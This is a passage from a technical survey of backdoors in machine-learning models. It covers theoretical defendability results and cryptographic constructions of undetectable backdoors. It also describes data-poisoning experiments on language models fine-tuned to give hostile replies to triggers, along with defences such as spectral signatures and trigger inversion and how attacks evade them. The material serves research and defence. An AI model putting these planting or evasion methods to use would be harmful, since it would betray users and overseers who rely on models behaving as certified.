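In the second case, 200 examples are far too few to determine a function from such a rich class. If the defender used 200 million examples, about 200,000 of them could be inputs on which the backdoored function differs from the honest one, and the new models would then learn the backdoor too. The defence is sure to beat guessing if ε is below about one in 30 million, and no defence is guaranteed to beat guessing if ε is above about one in a million. Between those values, the constants leave some uncertainty.

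The attack behind the upper limit starts with a million inputs that F can label in every possible way. The attacker makes D uniform over nearly all of them and chooses f by labelling them at random. To plant the backdoor, the attacker flips the label of the trigger. Flipping one random label gives another random labelling, so the defender learns nothing from looking at the function.

Real data are much easier for a defender. Photographs have regularities, and honest models don't label them at random. The 50% in the table therefore means that for some distribution and some honest function, every defence fails. A defender of an ordinary image classifier may still detect a backdoor. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post explaining the work by the Alignment Research Center, where it was done, adds that because this defence relies on learning, it would work better wherever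 neural networks learn from fewer examples than bounds based on d require.

Christiano and colleagues also analyse a defender who, instead of retraining, picks a random function from F, favouring those that agree closely with the suspect model, and checks whether it gives the same output as that model on the suspect input. The defender must favour close agreement strongly enough that the sampled functions are accurate, but weakly enough that centring the selection on f or f* makes little difference. This defence needs one sampled function instead of hundreds of retrained models, and its guarantee is worse only by a logarithmic factor. Christiano and colleagues consider it more promising for real backdoors because a defender might approximate it by slightly varying the suspect model's weights.

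### When computing time is limited

The learning method in the proof takes exponential time, so it can't be used for anything large. Christiano and colleagues therefore also ask which classes are efficiently defendable, meaning a defender can win in polynomial time when ε is below some polynomial limit.

If an efficient algorithm can learn a class from random examples, the class is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use that algorithm in place of the slow method. But a class can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable, at least in a model where every program can consult a shared table of random bits. Consider 2ⁿ functions that each read a different part of the table. No efficient learner can predict them, but any two of them differ on about half of all inputs. The attacker therefore has no f* that resembles f, and the defender wins by accepting everything.

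Christiano and colleagues admit that this example is contrived, and their fix is only partial. They allow each function one exception, stated explicitly in its description, so that the attacker always has a valid backdoor. The defender then checks whether the suspect input is the exception. They know of no natural class that is efficiently defendable but provably hard to learn, and they leave open whether circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable.

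Decision trees come closer to a natural example. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, branching on each bit's value, until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to look at the depth of the leaf that the suspect input reaches. A leaf reached after checking k different bits covers a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender wants 95% confidence. The defender flags any input whose leaf receives at most 0.05/1,000 of all inputs, which means the tree checks 15 or more bits to reach that leaf. False alarms are rare on a tree without a backdoor, because 1,000 such leaves together receive at most 5% of inputs. Now consider the inputs that share the trigger's leaf in both f and f*. The two functions give different answers on all of them, and they make up at least the product of the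 two leaves' shares, so this product can't exceed ε. If ε is below (0.05/1,000)², or one in 400 million, at least one of the two leaves must be deep enough to flag. The defender catches the trigger if the leaf in f* is deep enough. Otherwise the leaf in f must be, and the randomly drawn trigger x* lands in such a leaf at most 5% of the time.

This check takes one run of the tree and no training examples, so no learning algorithm could match it. As far as Christiano and colleagues know, it is an open question whether an efficient algorithm can learn such trees from random examples alone. The check also depends on the tree's structure, whereas retraining uses only the tree's outputs. Similar checks on other models may need more care. Christiano and colleagues give a logical formula with a backdoor on a single input, written so that at every gate, each combination of incoming signals occurs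 on at least an eighth of random inputs. A defender looking for unusual signals at individual gates would therefore find none.

### Programs that hide their own workings

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, efficient defence is impossible for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. One of these assumptions is that indistinguishability obfuscation exists. This kind of obfuscation rewrites a program without changing its behaviour, so that no efficient algorithm can determine which of two equivalent programs of the same size was the original. Cryptographers constructed such an obfuscator in 2021 from well-studied assumptions, but these constructions are still far too slow for everyday programs.

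In the proof, the function without a backdoor is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. To plant the backdoor, the attacker modifies the key so that it works on every input except the trigger, writes a wrong output for the trigger into the program, and obfuscates the result. The modified key reveals nothing useful about the correct output at the trigger, so even a defender who has the whole program and knows the trigger can't efficiently tell whether the program's output there is correct.

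The backdoor affects one input in 2ⁿ, or about one in 10³⁰ for 100-bit inputs. Because the VC dimension grows only polynomially with n, a defender with unlimited time would almost always win, so the attacker is protected only by the defender's lack of time. This is also a harder result than hiding a backdoor from someone who has only the model, as the cryptographic backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues do, because here the defender also sees the input that triggers it.

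Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like this construction. An attacker who writes the weights by hand has more freedom, but would need an obfuscator that is practical at that scale.

### Why the two results are compatible

Pichler and colleagues prove that a universal detector can fail even on single inputs, while Christiano and colleagues give a method that recognises triggers. Their assumptions differ on almost every point.

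| | Pichler and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the defender has | At most the training data and the exact clean distribution | The full model, random inputs from D and the suspect input |
| What the defender knows about the attack | Only that poisoned data differ a lot from clean data | The class F and the limit ε |
| Where triggered inputs come from | A distribution chosen by the attacker | The same distribution as ordinary inputs |
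| What counts as an attack | A change in the data | A change in the model's answer to the trigger |

The secret-list attack shows why there is no contradiction. It changes the data without changing the model's answers, so the attacker in the game would have no valid f* and the defender would win. Conversely, a trigger in the game is drawn from D like any other input, so a detector that looked only for unusual inputs would miss it. The defender can still notice that the suspect model's answer to the trigger is strange compared with its other answers.

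The results agree even when nothing limits the attacker. If F contains every function of a CIFAR-10 image, its VC dimension is the number of possible images, and the defender in the game can do no better than guess for any realistic ε. Defence becomes possible when the attacker can use only a limited set of functions, the trigger is random, and ε is small.

The random trigger is the hardest of these conditions to find in practice. A draw from D would almost never produce the corner pixel in BadNets or the token "cf", so ε is practically zero for both. However small ε is, the theorem gives no guarantee for inputs outside D, because training on ordinary inputs doesn't determine what a new model will output there. The new models might well ignore a bright pixel and classify the digit correctly, which would expose the trigger, but that would be an empirical finding. Topics and writing styles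 raise the opposite problem, since ordinary inputs often meet such conditions far more than once in a million.

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) changes the framework by fixing the distribution in advance and letting the attacker choose particular inputs. The first change helps the defender and the second helps the attacker, so neither framework is simply stronger than the other. It too proves that a defence exists whenever the VC dimension is bounded. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues drop the requirement to flag anything. Their defender has only black-box access and must replace the suspect model's answer with one that is accurate on average. According to Christiano and colleagues, they achieve this efficiently for functions that are close to linear or polynomial, a narrow range compared with what neural networks can compute.

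## Backdoors hidden by cryptography and the limits of data poisoning

The defender in Christiano and colleagues' game sees both the model and the suspect input. Someone who has just bought or downloaded a model has no such input and wants to know whether the model contains a backdoor. Cryptographers have proved that no efficient test can determine this for some kinds of model if the attacker controls how the model is made. Kaneko's theorem of October 2026 explains why attackers who only poison the training data are in a weaker position.

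### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the formal definition of a backdoor. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a loan classifier. Instead of the agreed training algorithm, a dishonest company runs one that returns both a classifier and a secret key. With the key, the company can reverse the bank's decision on any loan application by changing the application slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount.

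The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the dishonest classifier from an honest one. "Efficient" means that the running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The quality of a test is its advantage,

|P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags an honest model)|,

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. Cryptographers usually require the advantage to be negligible, meaning that as the problem size n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other fraction of this form.

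Some results below prove only that the advantage tends to zero, which is weaker than proving that it is negligible. Suppose a supplier puts a backdoor into every model it sells, and a test has an advantage of 1%. The test is useless on a single model, but over tens of thousands of models the excess of flags would reveal that the supplier is planting backdoors. If the advantage is negligible, no feasible number of models is enough to reveal this.

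A backdoor can be undetectable to black-box tests or, more strongly, to white-box tests, which are given the model's weights and, in the strongest results, the training data too. In both cases the tester may know the attacker's method but not the key. Pichler and colleagues' universal detector fails because it has too little information, whereas a white-box test can fail with all the information it needs because extracting it would take too long.

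Undetectable triggers must also be rare, since a tester with labelled examples would notice the loss of clean accuracy that common triggers cause. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that triggered inputs must make up a vanishing share of ordinary data. A topic that users raise every day therefore can't trigger a backdoor that is undetectable in this sense, at least if testers can recognise the bad answers.

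### A signature as the trigger

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. In the first construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, an input meets the trigger condition if it contains a valid signature.

This works for any classifier. Even someone who can query both the original and the backdoored version can't efficiently find an input on which they differ. The proof assumes only that secure signature schemes exist, which is true if some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. That is about the weakest assumption in cryptography.

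The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that someone who has seen many triggered inputs still can't make a new one. In BadNets, by contrast, anyone who sees one stop sign with a yellow square can copy the square. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a signature backdoor can survive further training by the user.

The guarantee covers only black-box tests. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the part of the model that checks signatures is visible in the weights. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* applies the idea to image classifiers and keeps the check in a separate block next to the network, where anyone with the code would find it. The paper also proposes legitimate uses, such as proving who owns a model.

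### Tampering with the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues use random-feature learning to hide a backdoor from someone who can see the weights. The first layer of such a model has fixed random weights, and training adjusts only what comes after it. The dishonest company runs the agreed algorithm on the bank's data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even if it later reveals those numbers, no efficient test can distinguish them from untampered ones.

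They prove this for two types of model. The first uses random Fourier features, which are waves, and the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The second is a network with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, and the proof assumes that sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) is hard.

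Ordinary principal component analysis finds the directions in which data vary most. In the sparse version used here, a tester receives t vectors with d coordinates each and must decide which of two distributions they came from:

- N(0, I), in which every coordinate is independent Gaussian noise with variance 1
- N(0, I + θvvᵀ), in which the vectors vary slightly more along a secret direction v that involves only k of the coordinates

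Each vector holds the weights of one hidden unit, and θ is the extra variance. The direction is easy to detect when θ is large, and no test can detect it when θ is tiny. For values in between, an exhaustive search would succeed, but no known fast method does. This presumed hard range requires k to be at most about √d and θ to be well below k√(ln d/t). With d = 10,000 and k = 100, an exhaustive search would have to cover about 10²⁴² ways to choose the coordinates.

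The evidence for hardness is a link to the planted clique problem, where the task is to detect a small group in a large random network whose members are all connected to one another. Researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can detect the group if it is small enough, but nobody has proved this.

In the ReLU construction, the secret direction is sparse and is also the trigger, so the trigger is sparse. Trying every candidate can find a one-pixel trigger, but it is impossible here because there are 10²⁴² possible sets of coordinates.

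Both constructions have weaknesses. Eggen and colleagues note that the advantage in the ReLU case tends to zero but isn't negligible. The Fourier construction's weakness is worse because, as *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* reports, an outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. Its backdoor is hidden but gives the owner no power that other people lack.

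A client can also block this route by supplying the random numbers and requiring proof that the company used them. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that such proofs require considerably more computation than the training itself. This remedy also doesn't help a client who relies on the company's expertise to design the training.

These results also limit robustness certification. Suppose a training algorithm produces classifiers with no adversarial examples. If an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in such a classifier, the backdoored version has an adversarial example near every input, but no efficient test can distinguish it from the original. No efficient method could then certify a delivered classifier as robust.

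### A backdoor that slow tests miss too

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa prove a stronger form of undetectability for deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed matrix of independent Gaussian weights that compresses n input numbers into m.
- The remaining layers stretch or shrink distances only by limited factors.
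- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values.

The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is then at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, so no test can distinguish them with a larger advantage, however long it runs.

The bound is nearly tight, because a simple test, summing the squares of the first layer's weights, comes close to it. If n = 10,000 and m = 100, the sum averages a million in an honest model and about 100 less in a backdoored one. It varies randomly by about 1,400, so the test has an advantage of only about 3%. Reducing that to 0.3% would require n/m to be a hundred times larger.

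The owner of this backdoor holds a secret pattern of +1s and −1s, one for each input coordinate. Adding the pattern to any input barely changes the network's output, although changing every coordinate would normally change it more. In a demonstration with pictures of clothing, the network's outputs for a boot and its altered copy were much closer than its outputs for two different boots. An attacker could use such pairs to make a system treat two different inputs as the same. If standard lattice problems are hard, nobody without the pattern can efficiently find even one comparable pair.

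Bogdanov and colleagues get this strength partly by using a different kind of backdoor, whose owner can't choose the network's output label. Honestly trained networks of this type also contain such pairs, but nobody can efficiently find them, so the attacker's only gain is knowing some of them. The conditions also exclude an ordinary ResNet or language model, because its first layer is learned from data.

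### Pre-trained classifiers and a noisy reference

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, by Choudhary and colleagues, studies image classifiers used in practice, including Vision Transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. The attack changes only the fully connected layers at the end of the network.

No formula is available for the distribution of honest weights, so the baseline for comparison is an honest pre-trained model with Gaussian noise added to some of its weights. The backdoored model has the same kind of noise plus a faint extra component along secret sparse directions. Telling the two apart is a sparse PCA problem, even for a defender who knows the original weights. The trigger doesn't have to be sparse, because the sparsity is only in the directions inside the network.

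The theorem assumes that sparse PCA is hard and that the extra component is weak enough compared with the noise. It also assumes that the original classifier is confident enough on nearly all inputs that the noise does not change its predictions. The advantage again tends to zero but is not negligible.

The main dispute is whether a sound detector must accept the noisy reference model. Choudhary and colleagues argue that it must, because the noisy model makes the same predictions as an honest model, and that it must therefore accept most backdoored models too. Eggen and colleagues object that honest training doesn't produce weights like the noisy model's.

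The objection seems right. A website that hosts models could reject any model whose weights look noisy in this way. It would also reject some harmless models, but that matters little because few people would upload them. The theorem doesn't rule out such a detector, because it compares backdoored models only with noisy copies.

The experiments covered three networks and three data sets, with ten runs each. The attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was at least 93%. On German traffic signs it averaged between 61% and 75% and varied a lot between runs. Three published detectors had a mean advantage of 0.12, which is no better than guessing. Each advantage is the absolute difference in the share of models flagged between two groups of ten, so a detector that flagged 30% of models at random would average about 0.16.

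Measuring accuracy would often have worked better. On CIFAR-10, the noisy ResNet-18 models averaged 86.8% and the backdoored ones 78.3%. On photographs of house numbers, they averaged 94.3% and 85.2%. Anyone who knew what accuracy to expect would have suspected most of the backdoored ResNet-18 models without inspecting their weights. The Vision Transformers lost much less accuracy, only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10.

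This shows that the guarantee doesn't yet hold at the sizes tested. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes networks whose layers grow without limit. The paper's check on θ, the strength of the extra component, is also too weak. The paper reports that θ grows no faster than k, but the hard range requires θ to be well below k√(ln d/t). That limit is smaller than k whenever t, the number of weight columns the attacker alters, is more than ln d, which is about 6 for a layer with 512 inputs.

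An undetectable backdoor can sometimes be removed. Choudhary and colleagues retrained the final layers of backdoored networks on a few hundred clean images. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 99% in two of the three networks but dropped from 93.5% to 40.3% in ResNet-18. On house numbers, it dropped from 80.4% to 3.1% in ResNet-18.

### A conjecture about learned directions

Eggen and colleagues describe an attack that does not use the noise. Any network that separates two classes has an internal direction that leads from one class to the other, and the attack amplifies a sparse version of it. They argue that honest training also produces strong directions, so a test for amplified ones would raise many false alarms.

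Backdoors of this kind are only conjectured to be undetectable. The paper refers to a formal guarantee in its discussion, but correctly acknowledges in its limitations section that no proof exists for these networks. The proof for random ReLU networks relied on a random secret direction and a known distribution of honest weights. Here the distribution is unknown and the direction isn't random, so a defender can estimate the direction. The conjecture also covers only clients who cannot train a clean model for comparison.

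The experiments covered 16 pairs of classes, using ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images. The backdoored models put between 85% and 100% of triggered images into the target class. But clean models also put between 0% and 96% of the same images into that class, so part of the success comes from ordinary adversarial examples. The backdoor added 41 percentage points in the median case and 11 or fewer in five of the 16. When the Vision Transformer misclassified automobiles as trucks, the backdoor raised the success rate only from 91% to 95%.

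Clean accuracy fell by up to 9 points. Neural Cleanse, a defence that searches for an unusually small change that makes a model assign images to one class, missed the backdoor in all 16 cases. Most of the backdoors still worked after inactive weights were removed or large ones were capped, though their success rate fell as low as 35% in one case.

These are useful results about existing defences, but they hardly test the conjecture, because none of the defences checks whether someone has amplified a direction in the weights.

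### Poisoning is learning

All these attackers control the random numbers, the weights or the structure of the model. An attacker who only poisons data has to get the trigger condition into the model through examples. Kaneko proves that this requirement rules out cryptographic protection against reconstruction.

Let the trigger condition V(x) be 1 if the input x is triggered and 0 otherwise. In Kaneko's model, V may influence training only through the labels and the choice of input distribution D. The training procedure receives m inputs drawn from D, each labelled with V(x), and learns to give the attacker's response when V(x) is 1. The network design, settings and random numbers don't depend on V. The attacker may, for instance, choose D so that half of the inputs are triggered, but the backdoor must then work on inputs from the same D.

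The attack succeeds if the model misbehaves on nearly all triggered inputs and on very few others. The second requirement matters because a model that always misbehaves has an attack success rate of 100%, even though its behavior doesn't depend on the trigger.

The proof is short:

1. Suppose training on m labelled examples produces a successfully backdoored model.
2. Run that model on new inputs and record whether it gives the attacker's response. This defines a yes/no function h that agrees with V on most inputs.
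3. Everything h contains about V came from the m labelled examples. Training followed by this check is therefore an algorithm that learns V from examples.
4. A defender with m labelled examples from D can run the same algorithm and expect an equally accurate copy of V.

For example, suppose the backdoored model misses 5% of triggered inputs and fires on 2% of the others. If 10% of inputs are triggered, h is wrong on 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.3% of all inputs. The defender's error rate should be about the same.

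Conversely, if no efficient algorithm can learn V from examples, no efficient poisoning attack can install it. This rules out the many cryptographic functions that are easy to compute with a key but impossible to learn from examples without it. The attacker can't get around this by putting the key in the prompt, because a white-box defender can read it there. A key in the weights could only have got there through the labels, so the proof still applies.

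The proof assumes that the defender knows the training procedure and has enough labelled examples. Kaneko also requires the model to be self-contained, which excludes one that queries a remote server to check whether an input is triggered. The proof doesn't need the further assumptions behind Kaneko's separate VC-dimension bound, because the defender repeats what the attacker did.

### Testing the theorem on language models

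Kaneko tested the theorem on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The attacker fine-tuned a model to give a fixed hostile reply to triggered inputs. The defender fine-tuned the same original model to answer yes or no when asked whether an input was triggered. Accuracy is the average of the accuracies on triggered and untriggered inputs, so 0.5 is chance.

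In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. One trigger condition was met if the number in a single secret position was at least 512. The other used a dense secret key of 16 weights, one for each position, and was met if the weighted sum of the input's numbers left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Learning this second condition is a small version of a problem that real cryptography relies on.

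The table gives the results for 10,000 triggered training examples. The first two rows show the range across the four models, and the other rows show averages.

| Trigger condition | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| Dense secret key | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.51 |
| Sentence structure (*Hidden Killer*) | 0.86 | 0.84 |
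| Writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Statistical pattern over many words | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Both numerical conditions depend on a secret, but the attacker could install only the simple one, and the defender could reconstruct that one. With the dense key, the attacker's models memorized their training examples without finding the rule, reaching accuracies of 0.82 to 0.87 on those examples but performing at chance on new ones.

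A list of 16 numbers is too short for cryptographic security. As Kaneko says, the relevant obstacle at this size is that gradient descent can't find such rules, though another algorithm might.

For the simple condition, a defender may need far fewer examples than the attacker. A program that checks each of the 16 positions would find the right one from ten triggered examples about 98.5% of the time, because each wrong position has a 1/1,024 chance of passing all ten checks. With ten triggered examples, the language models were still at chance, and with 1,000 the attacker's accuracy was between 0.68 and 0.83. But the program works only if the defender has guessed what kind of condition to look for.

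The second experiment used ordinary text and a trigger that required between one and ten strings to appear together. The untriggered examples included texts with all but one of the strings. Kaneko recorded the smallest training set, out of six sizes from 30 to 10,000, that brought the error down to 5%. The attacker needed either the same size as the defender or the next size down. Each size is about three times the previous one, so the true requirements could differ by up to about a factor of ten.

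In that comparison, the defender received correct labels. Kaneko also tested a defender that searched for likely triggers with Piccolo, a trigger-inversion method, and labeled them by observing the backdoored model's responses. With one or two strings, this defender needed nothing extra. With three to eight, it needed about one size more. With nine, some runs failed to reach 5% error, and with ten, most failed. For these triggers, finding informative examples was harder than learning from them.

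The last three rows of the table cover attacks from the literature, including BITE, whose trigger is a statistical pattern over many words. Attackers designed all three to escape particular detectors, but this gave them no protection against a defender with enough labelled examples. The backdoors also fired on 9% to 18% of untriggered test inputs, with the style backdoor the worst, so a user might well notice them. Most real defenders could not collect 10,000 triggered examples, and the results don't show whether the defender would do as well with far fewer.

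### How far the theorem reaches

Kaneko's paper is a recent single-author preprint that other researchers have had little time to check. This matters less for the theorem because its proof is only a few lines long, but other researchers need to repeat the experiments, including with other models.

The defender must already hold examples that are representative of D, which is difficult because the attacker chooses D. If D contains many near misses, such as texts with nine of the ten strings, the defender needs similar near misses to learn to distinguish them from texts that meet the condition. A log of ordinary conversations and a few incidents is unlikely to contain them.

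Several kinds of poisoning also fall outside the theorem:

- In clean-label poisoning, the labels don't reveal the trigger condition, so the attacker has to convey it through the choice or alteration of the inputs.
- An attacker can optimise the poisoned inputs against the condition, so that they carry information about it that the labels don't.
- The training trigger can differ from the test trigger, as in Flynn and colleagues' model.

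Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has used such a route to gain cryptographic protection, but there is no proof that it can't be done.

The theorem is also weaker than the word "reconstruct" suggests. A defender who has the model and can recognise the attacker's response can already copy V, as accurately as the backdoor itself computes it, by running the model on an input and checking for that response. This requires no retraining and works even if the attacker planted the backdoor directly in the weights. The theorem is therefore most useful when the attacker's response is hard to recognise, such as a wrong label that looks like an ordinary mistake.

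A retrained copy of V is also a neural network, so it can flag inputs like those in D, but it doesn't state the condition in words or produce new triggers. Kaneko says the result doesn't cover detecting, provoking or removing a backdoor. A poisoned model could in principle be hard to detect even though its trigger condition is easy to learn from examples.

### What each way in permits

Kaneko classifies earlier work by the channel through which information about the trigger condition reaches the model. The table extends this classification to the other 2026 results.

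| Channel | Strongest known guarantee for the attacker | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned examples | No cryptographic barrier to reconstruction (Kaneko) | The defender has enough labelled examples from the attacker's distribution |
| Poisoned inputs optimised against the condition | None known, and none ruled out | No theorem covers this case |
| A secret in the prompt | None against a white-box defender, who can read it (Kaneko) | The model is self-contained |
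| A signature check added to the model | Black-box undetectability for any model, and nobody else can make new triggers (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Secure signatures exist |
| Random numbers used in training, one hidden layer | White-box undetectability against efficient tests (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
| Random numbers used in training, many layers | White-box undetectability even against slow tests, but the owner can't choose the output (Bogdanov and colleagues) | A fixed random first layer, and for the owner's advantage, hard lattice problems |
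| Weights of a pre-trained classifier | No efficient test can tell it from a noisy copy of the honest model (Choudhary and colleagues); undetectability without added noise is a conjecture (Eggen and colleagues) | Sparse PCA is hard, and the noise leaves predictions unchanged; the conjecture has only experiments behind it |
| Free choice of the whole function | No efficient defender can recognise the trigger when it arrives (Christiano and colleagues) | Indistinguishability obfuscation and other standard cryptographic assumptions |

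## Defences that rest on a formal assumption about the trigger

Attackers who can only poison data have no known cryptographic way to hide a backdoor, so a defender may hope to detect it. Khaddaj and colleagues argued that detection requires some assumption. Some defenders have assumed that the network represents poisoned examples differently from clean ones, that the trigger is small, or that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Others assume a limit on the number of poisoned examples or rely on the structure of the correct function, without assuming anything about the trigger.

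### Poisoned examples that stand apart

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) presents the best-known defence based on latent separability, which examines one label at a time. Suppose most training images labelled "bird" are birds, but some are airplanes with a trigger. The airplanes don't stand out at the pixel level, because ordinary photographs vary so much. But training amplifies the trigger because it is strong evidence for the label on its own, so the two groups tend to separate inside the trained network.

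The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, take the network's internal representation R(x) of every example and subtract the average.
3. Find the direction v in which the results vary most.
4. Give each example the outlier score ((R(x) − average) · v)², remove the examples with the highest scores, and retrain.

The defender has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and the method removes 1.5 times that many from each label.

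Let ε be the poisoned share of the examples with a given label, and suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the groups if ε is below ½ and

(distance between the groups' averages)² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

There is then a cut-off along v with less than a fraction ε of the clean examples above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples below it. The cut-off exists because the distance between the two averages creates variance along the line joining them, and once that variance is well above σ², v must point roughly along that line.

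For the guarantee to hold, the averages must be about 11σ apart when ε = 5% and about 24σ apart when ε = 1%. Poisoned examples are therefore harder to catch when there are few of them, although the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The proof does not show that a network will produce such a distance, but Tran and colleagues observed it in experiments.

They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. The method usually removed all or nearly all of them. In one of the worst runs, 57 of 250 remained, but retraining still cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained only on clean data. The method also worked after they merged cats and dogs into a single class, which increases the variance among clean examples.

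The separation weakens when the trigger isn't the only evidence for the label. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on correctly labelled poisoned images with no visible trigger. Of 800 images, 100 were poisoned. The defence was allowed to remove 135, but for most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned ones.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, went further and designed attacks to violate the assumption. (The lead author is not the Qi of *Hidden Killer*.) They kept the true labels on some triggered images, so the network couldn't rely on the trigger alone, and used weaker, more varied triggers in training than at test time. In terms of the theorem, these changes should bring the two groups' averages closer together.

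With 150 mislabelled images in CIFAR-10, spectral signatures removed 98% of the poison from a BadNets attack but only 10% and 13% from the two new attacks. SPECTRE, a later defence of the same kind, removed at least 96% from each of the six older attacks tested and at most 7% from the new ones. After SPECTRE and retraining, the new backdoors still worked on 69% and 95% of triggered images.

Removing most of the poison may not be enough either. One older attack generates a different trigger for each image. Spectral signatures detected 88% of its 150 poisoned images, but the attack still had a 72% success rate after retraining with the 18 or so that remained.

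The new attacks became noticeably easier to detect when they used about 1,000 mislabelled images, and a classifier trained with labels for which examples were poisoned could still partly separate them from clean ones. Attackers who control training can make poisoned and clean examples indistinguishable, but Qi and colleagues leave open whether poisoning alone can do so.

Spectral signatures did poorly in the 2025 evaluation by Abad and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, the average attack success rate after the defence was 41% with 0.5% of the data poisoned, 80% with 5%, and 95% with 20%. Most of these tests were outside the theorem's range, so they don't contradict its result that a larger poisoned share is easier to catch. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. If an attacker relabels 0.5% of all 50,000 images to one class, the relabelled images make up a third of that class. At 1% they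 make up half of it, and at 5% they make up more than 80%, so the clean images become the outliers.

The 41% is still a problem despite that explanation, and a defender who doesn't know the poisoning fraction can't tell whether the theorem applies. Researchers still build on the method. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a paper on models that many parties train jointly, describes almost the same score as a way to find poisoned samples.

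### Small triggers

Trigger inversion needs the trained model and a few clean examples, but not the training data. The best-known version is Neural Cleanse, which *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. It assumes that the trigger is small. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign inputs to that class. Making a model label every input "dog" should normally require a large change, but if a red square is a backdoor trigger for "dog", the search should find a small one.

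Suppose the changes for ten classes have sizes 12, 40, 45, 48, 50, 52, 55, 57, 60 and 62. The median is 51, and the median distance from it is 6. For bell-shaped data, multiplying that distance by 1.48 estimates the standard deviation, here about 9. Neural Cleanse flags a class if the size of its change is more than two of these estimated standard deviations from the median, so it flags the class with size 12.

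No theorem about triggers supports this statistical test. Nothing guarantees that the search finds the smallest change or that the sizes for clean classes follow a bell curve. Even if the sizes do, false alarms are common. Each clean class has a 2.5% chance of falling below the lower limit, so if classes are independent, a clean model has a 22% chance of at least one false alarm with ten classes and a 92% chance with 100.

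TABOR, a related method, reduces false alarms by assuming more about the trigger. It looks for a geometric shape or symbol in a corner of the image and penalises large or scattered changes. These assumptions fit the yellow square in BadNets but not a hat or WaNet's warping. Abad and colleagues tested three detectors, including Neural Cleanse, on ten backdoored models per setting. The detectors caught successful BadNets attacks but missed successful attacks by Narcissus, a clean-label method.

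Jia and colleagues report that an attacker who runs the training can evade Neural Cleanse without changing the trigger, just by lowering the learning rate on the backdoored data. They avoid assumptions about the trigger by having several cloud companies repeat parts of the training and comparing the resulting models. A company that also trains a backdoor returns a model unlike the others. In a test where half the companies were malicious, the method identified 99.6% of the malicious ones. It assumes that some companies are honest and that the malicious ones don't collude. A client may find these assumptions easier to judge than the shape of an unknown trigger.

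### Other triggers that still work

Once defenders have reconstructed a trigger, they can try to train the model not to respond to it, using images that contain the trigger but have correct labels. In their 2026 work on alternative triggers, Abad and colleagues tested whether this and other repairs remove the backdoor or only the response to one trigger.

They first averaged the network's internal representations of clean images and of triggered ones. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is the backdoor direction d. For each image x, they then searched within a limit on pixel changes for the altered image x′ that maximises

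log P(target label given x′) + β × (representation of x′) · d,

where β sets how strongly the search must follow the backdoor direction. To check that d matters, they moved the representations of clean images along it. The average probability of the target label rose from 7% to about 90% after 60% of the distance that the real trigger covers.

The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after two repairs. BAN retrains the network while disturbing its neurons, and NAD trains it to imitate a clean network. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

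| Original trigger | Original after BAN | Alternative after BAN | Original after NAD | Alternative after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 12% | 81% | 9% | 63% |
| Blended image | 9% | 87% | 8% | 79% |
| WaNet | 9% | 82% | 10% | 68% |
| Different for each image | 21% | 74% | 10% | 85% |

These figures are lower than the 90% in the paper's introduction but still far above chance. Training on the alternative triggers with correct labels didn't help much either. For the first three attacks, a new search on the retrained network succeeded on 95% to 99% of images, even though each pixel value could change by at most 8/255 of its range.

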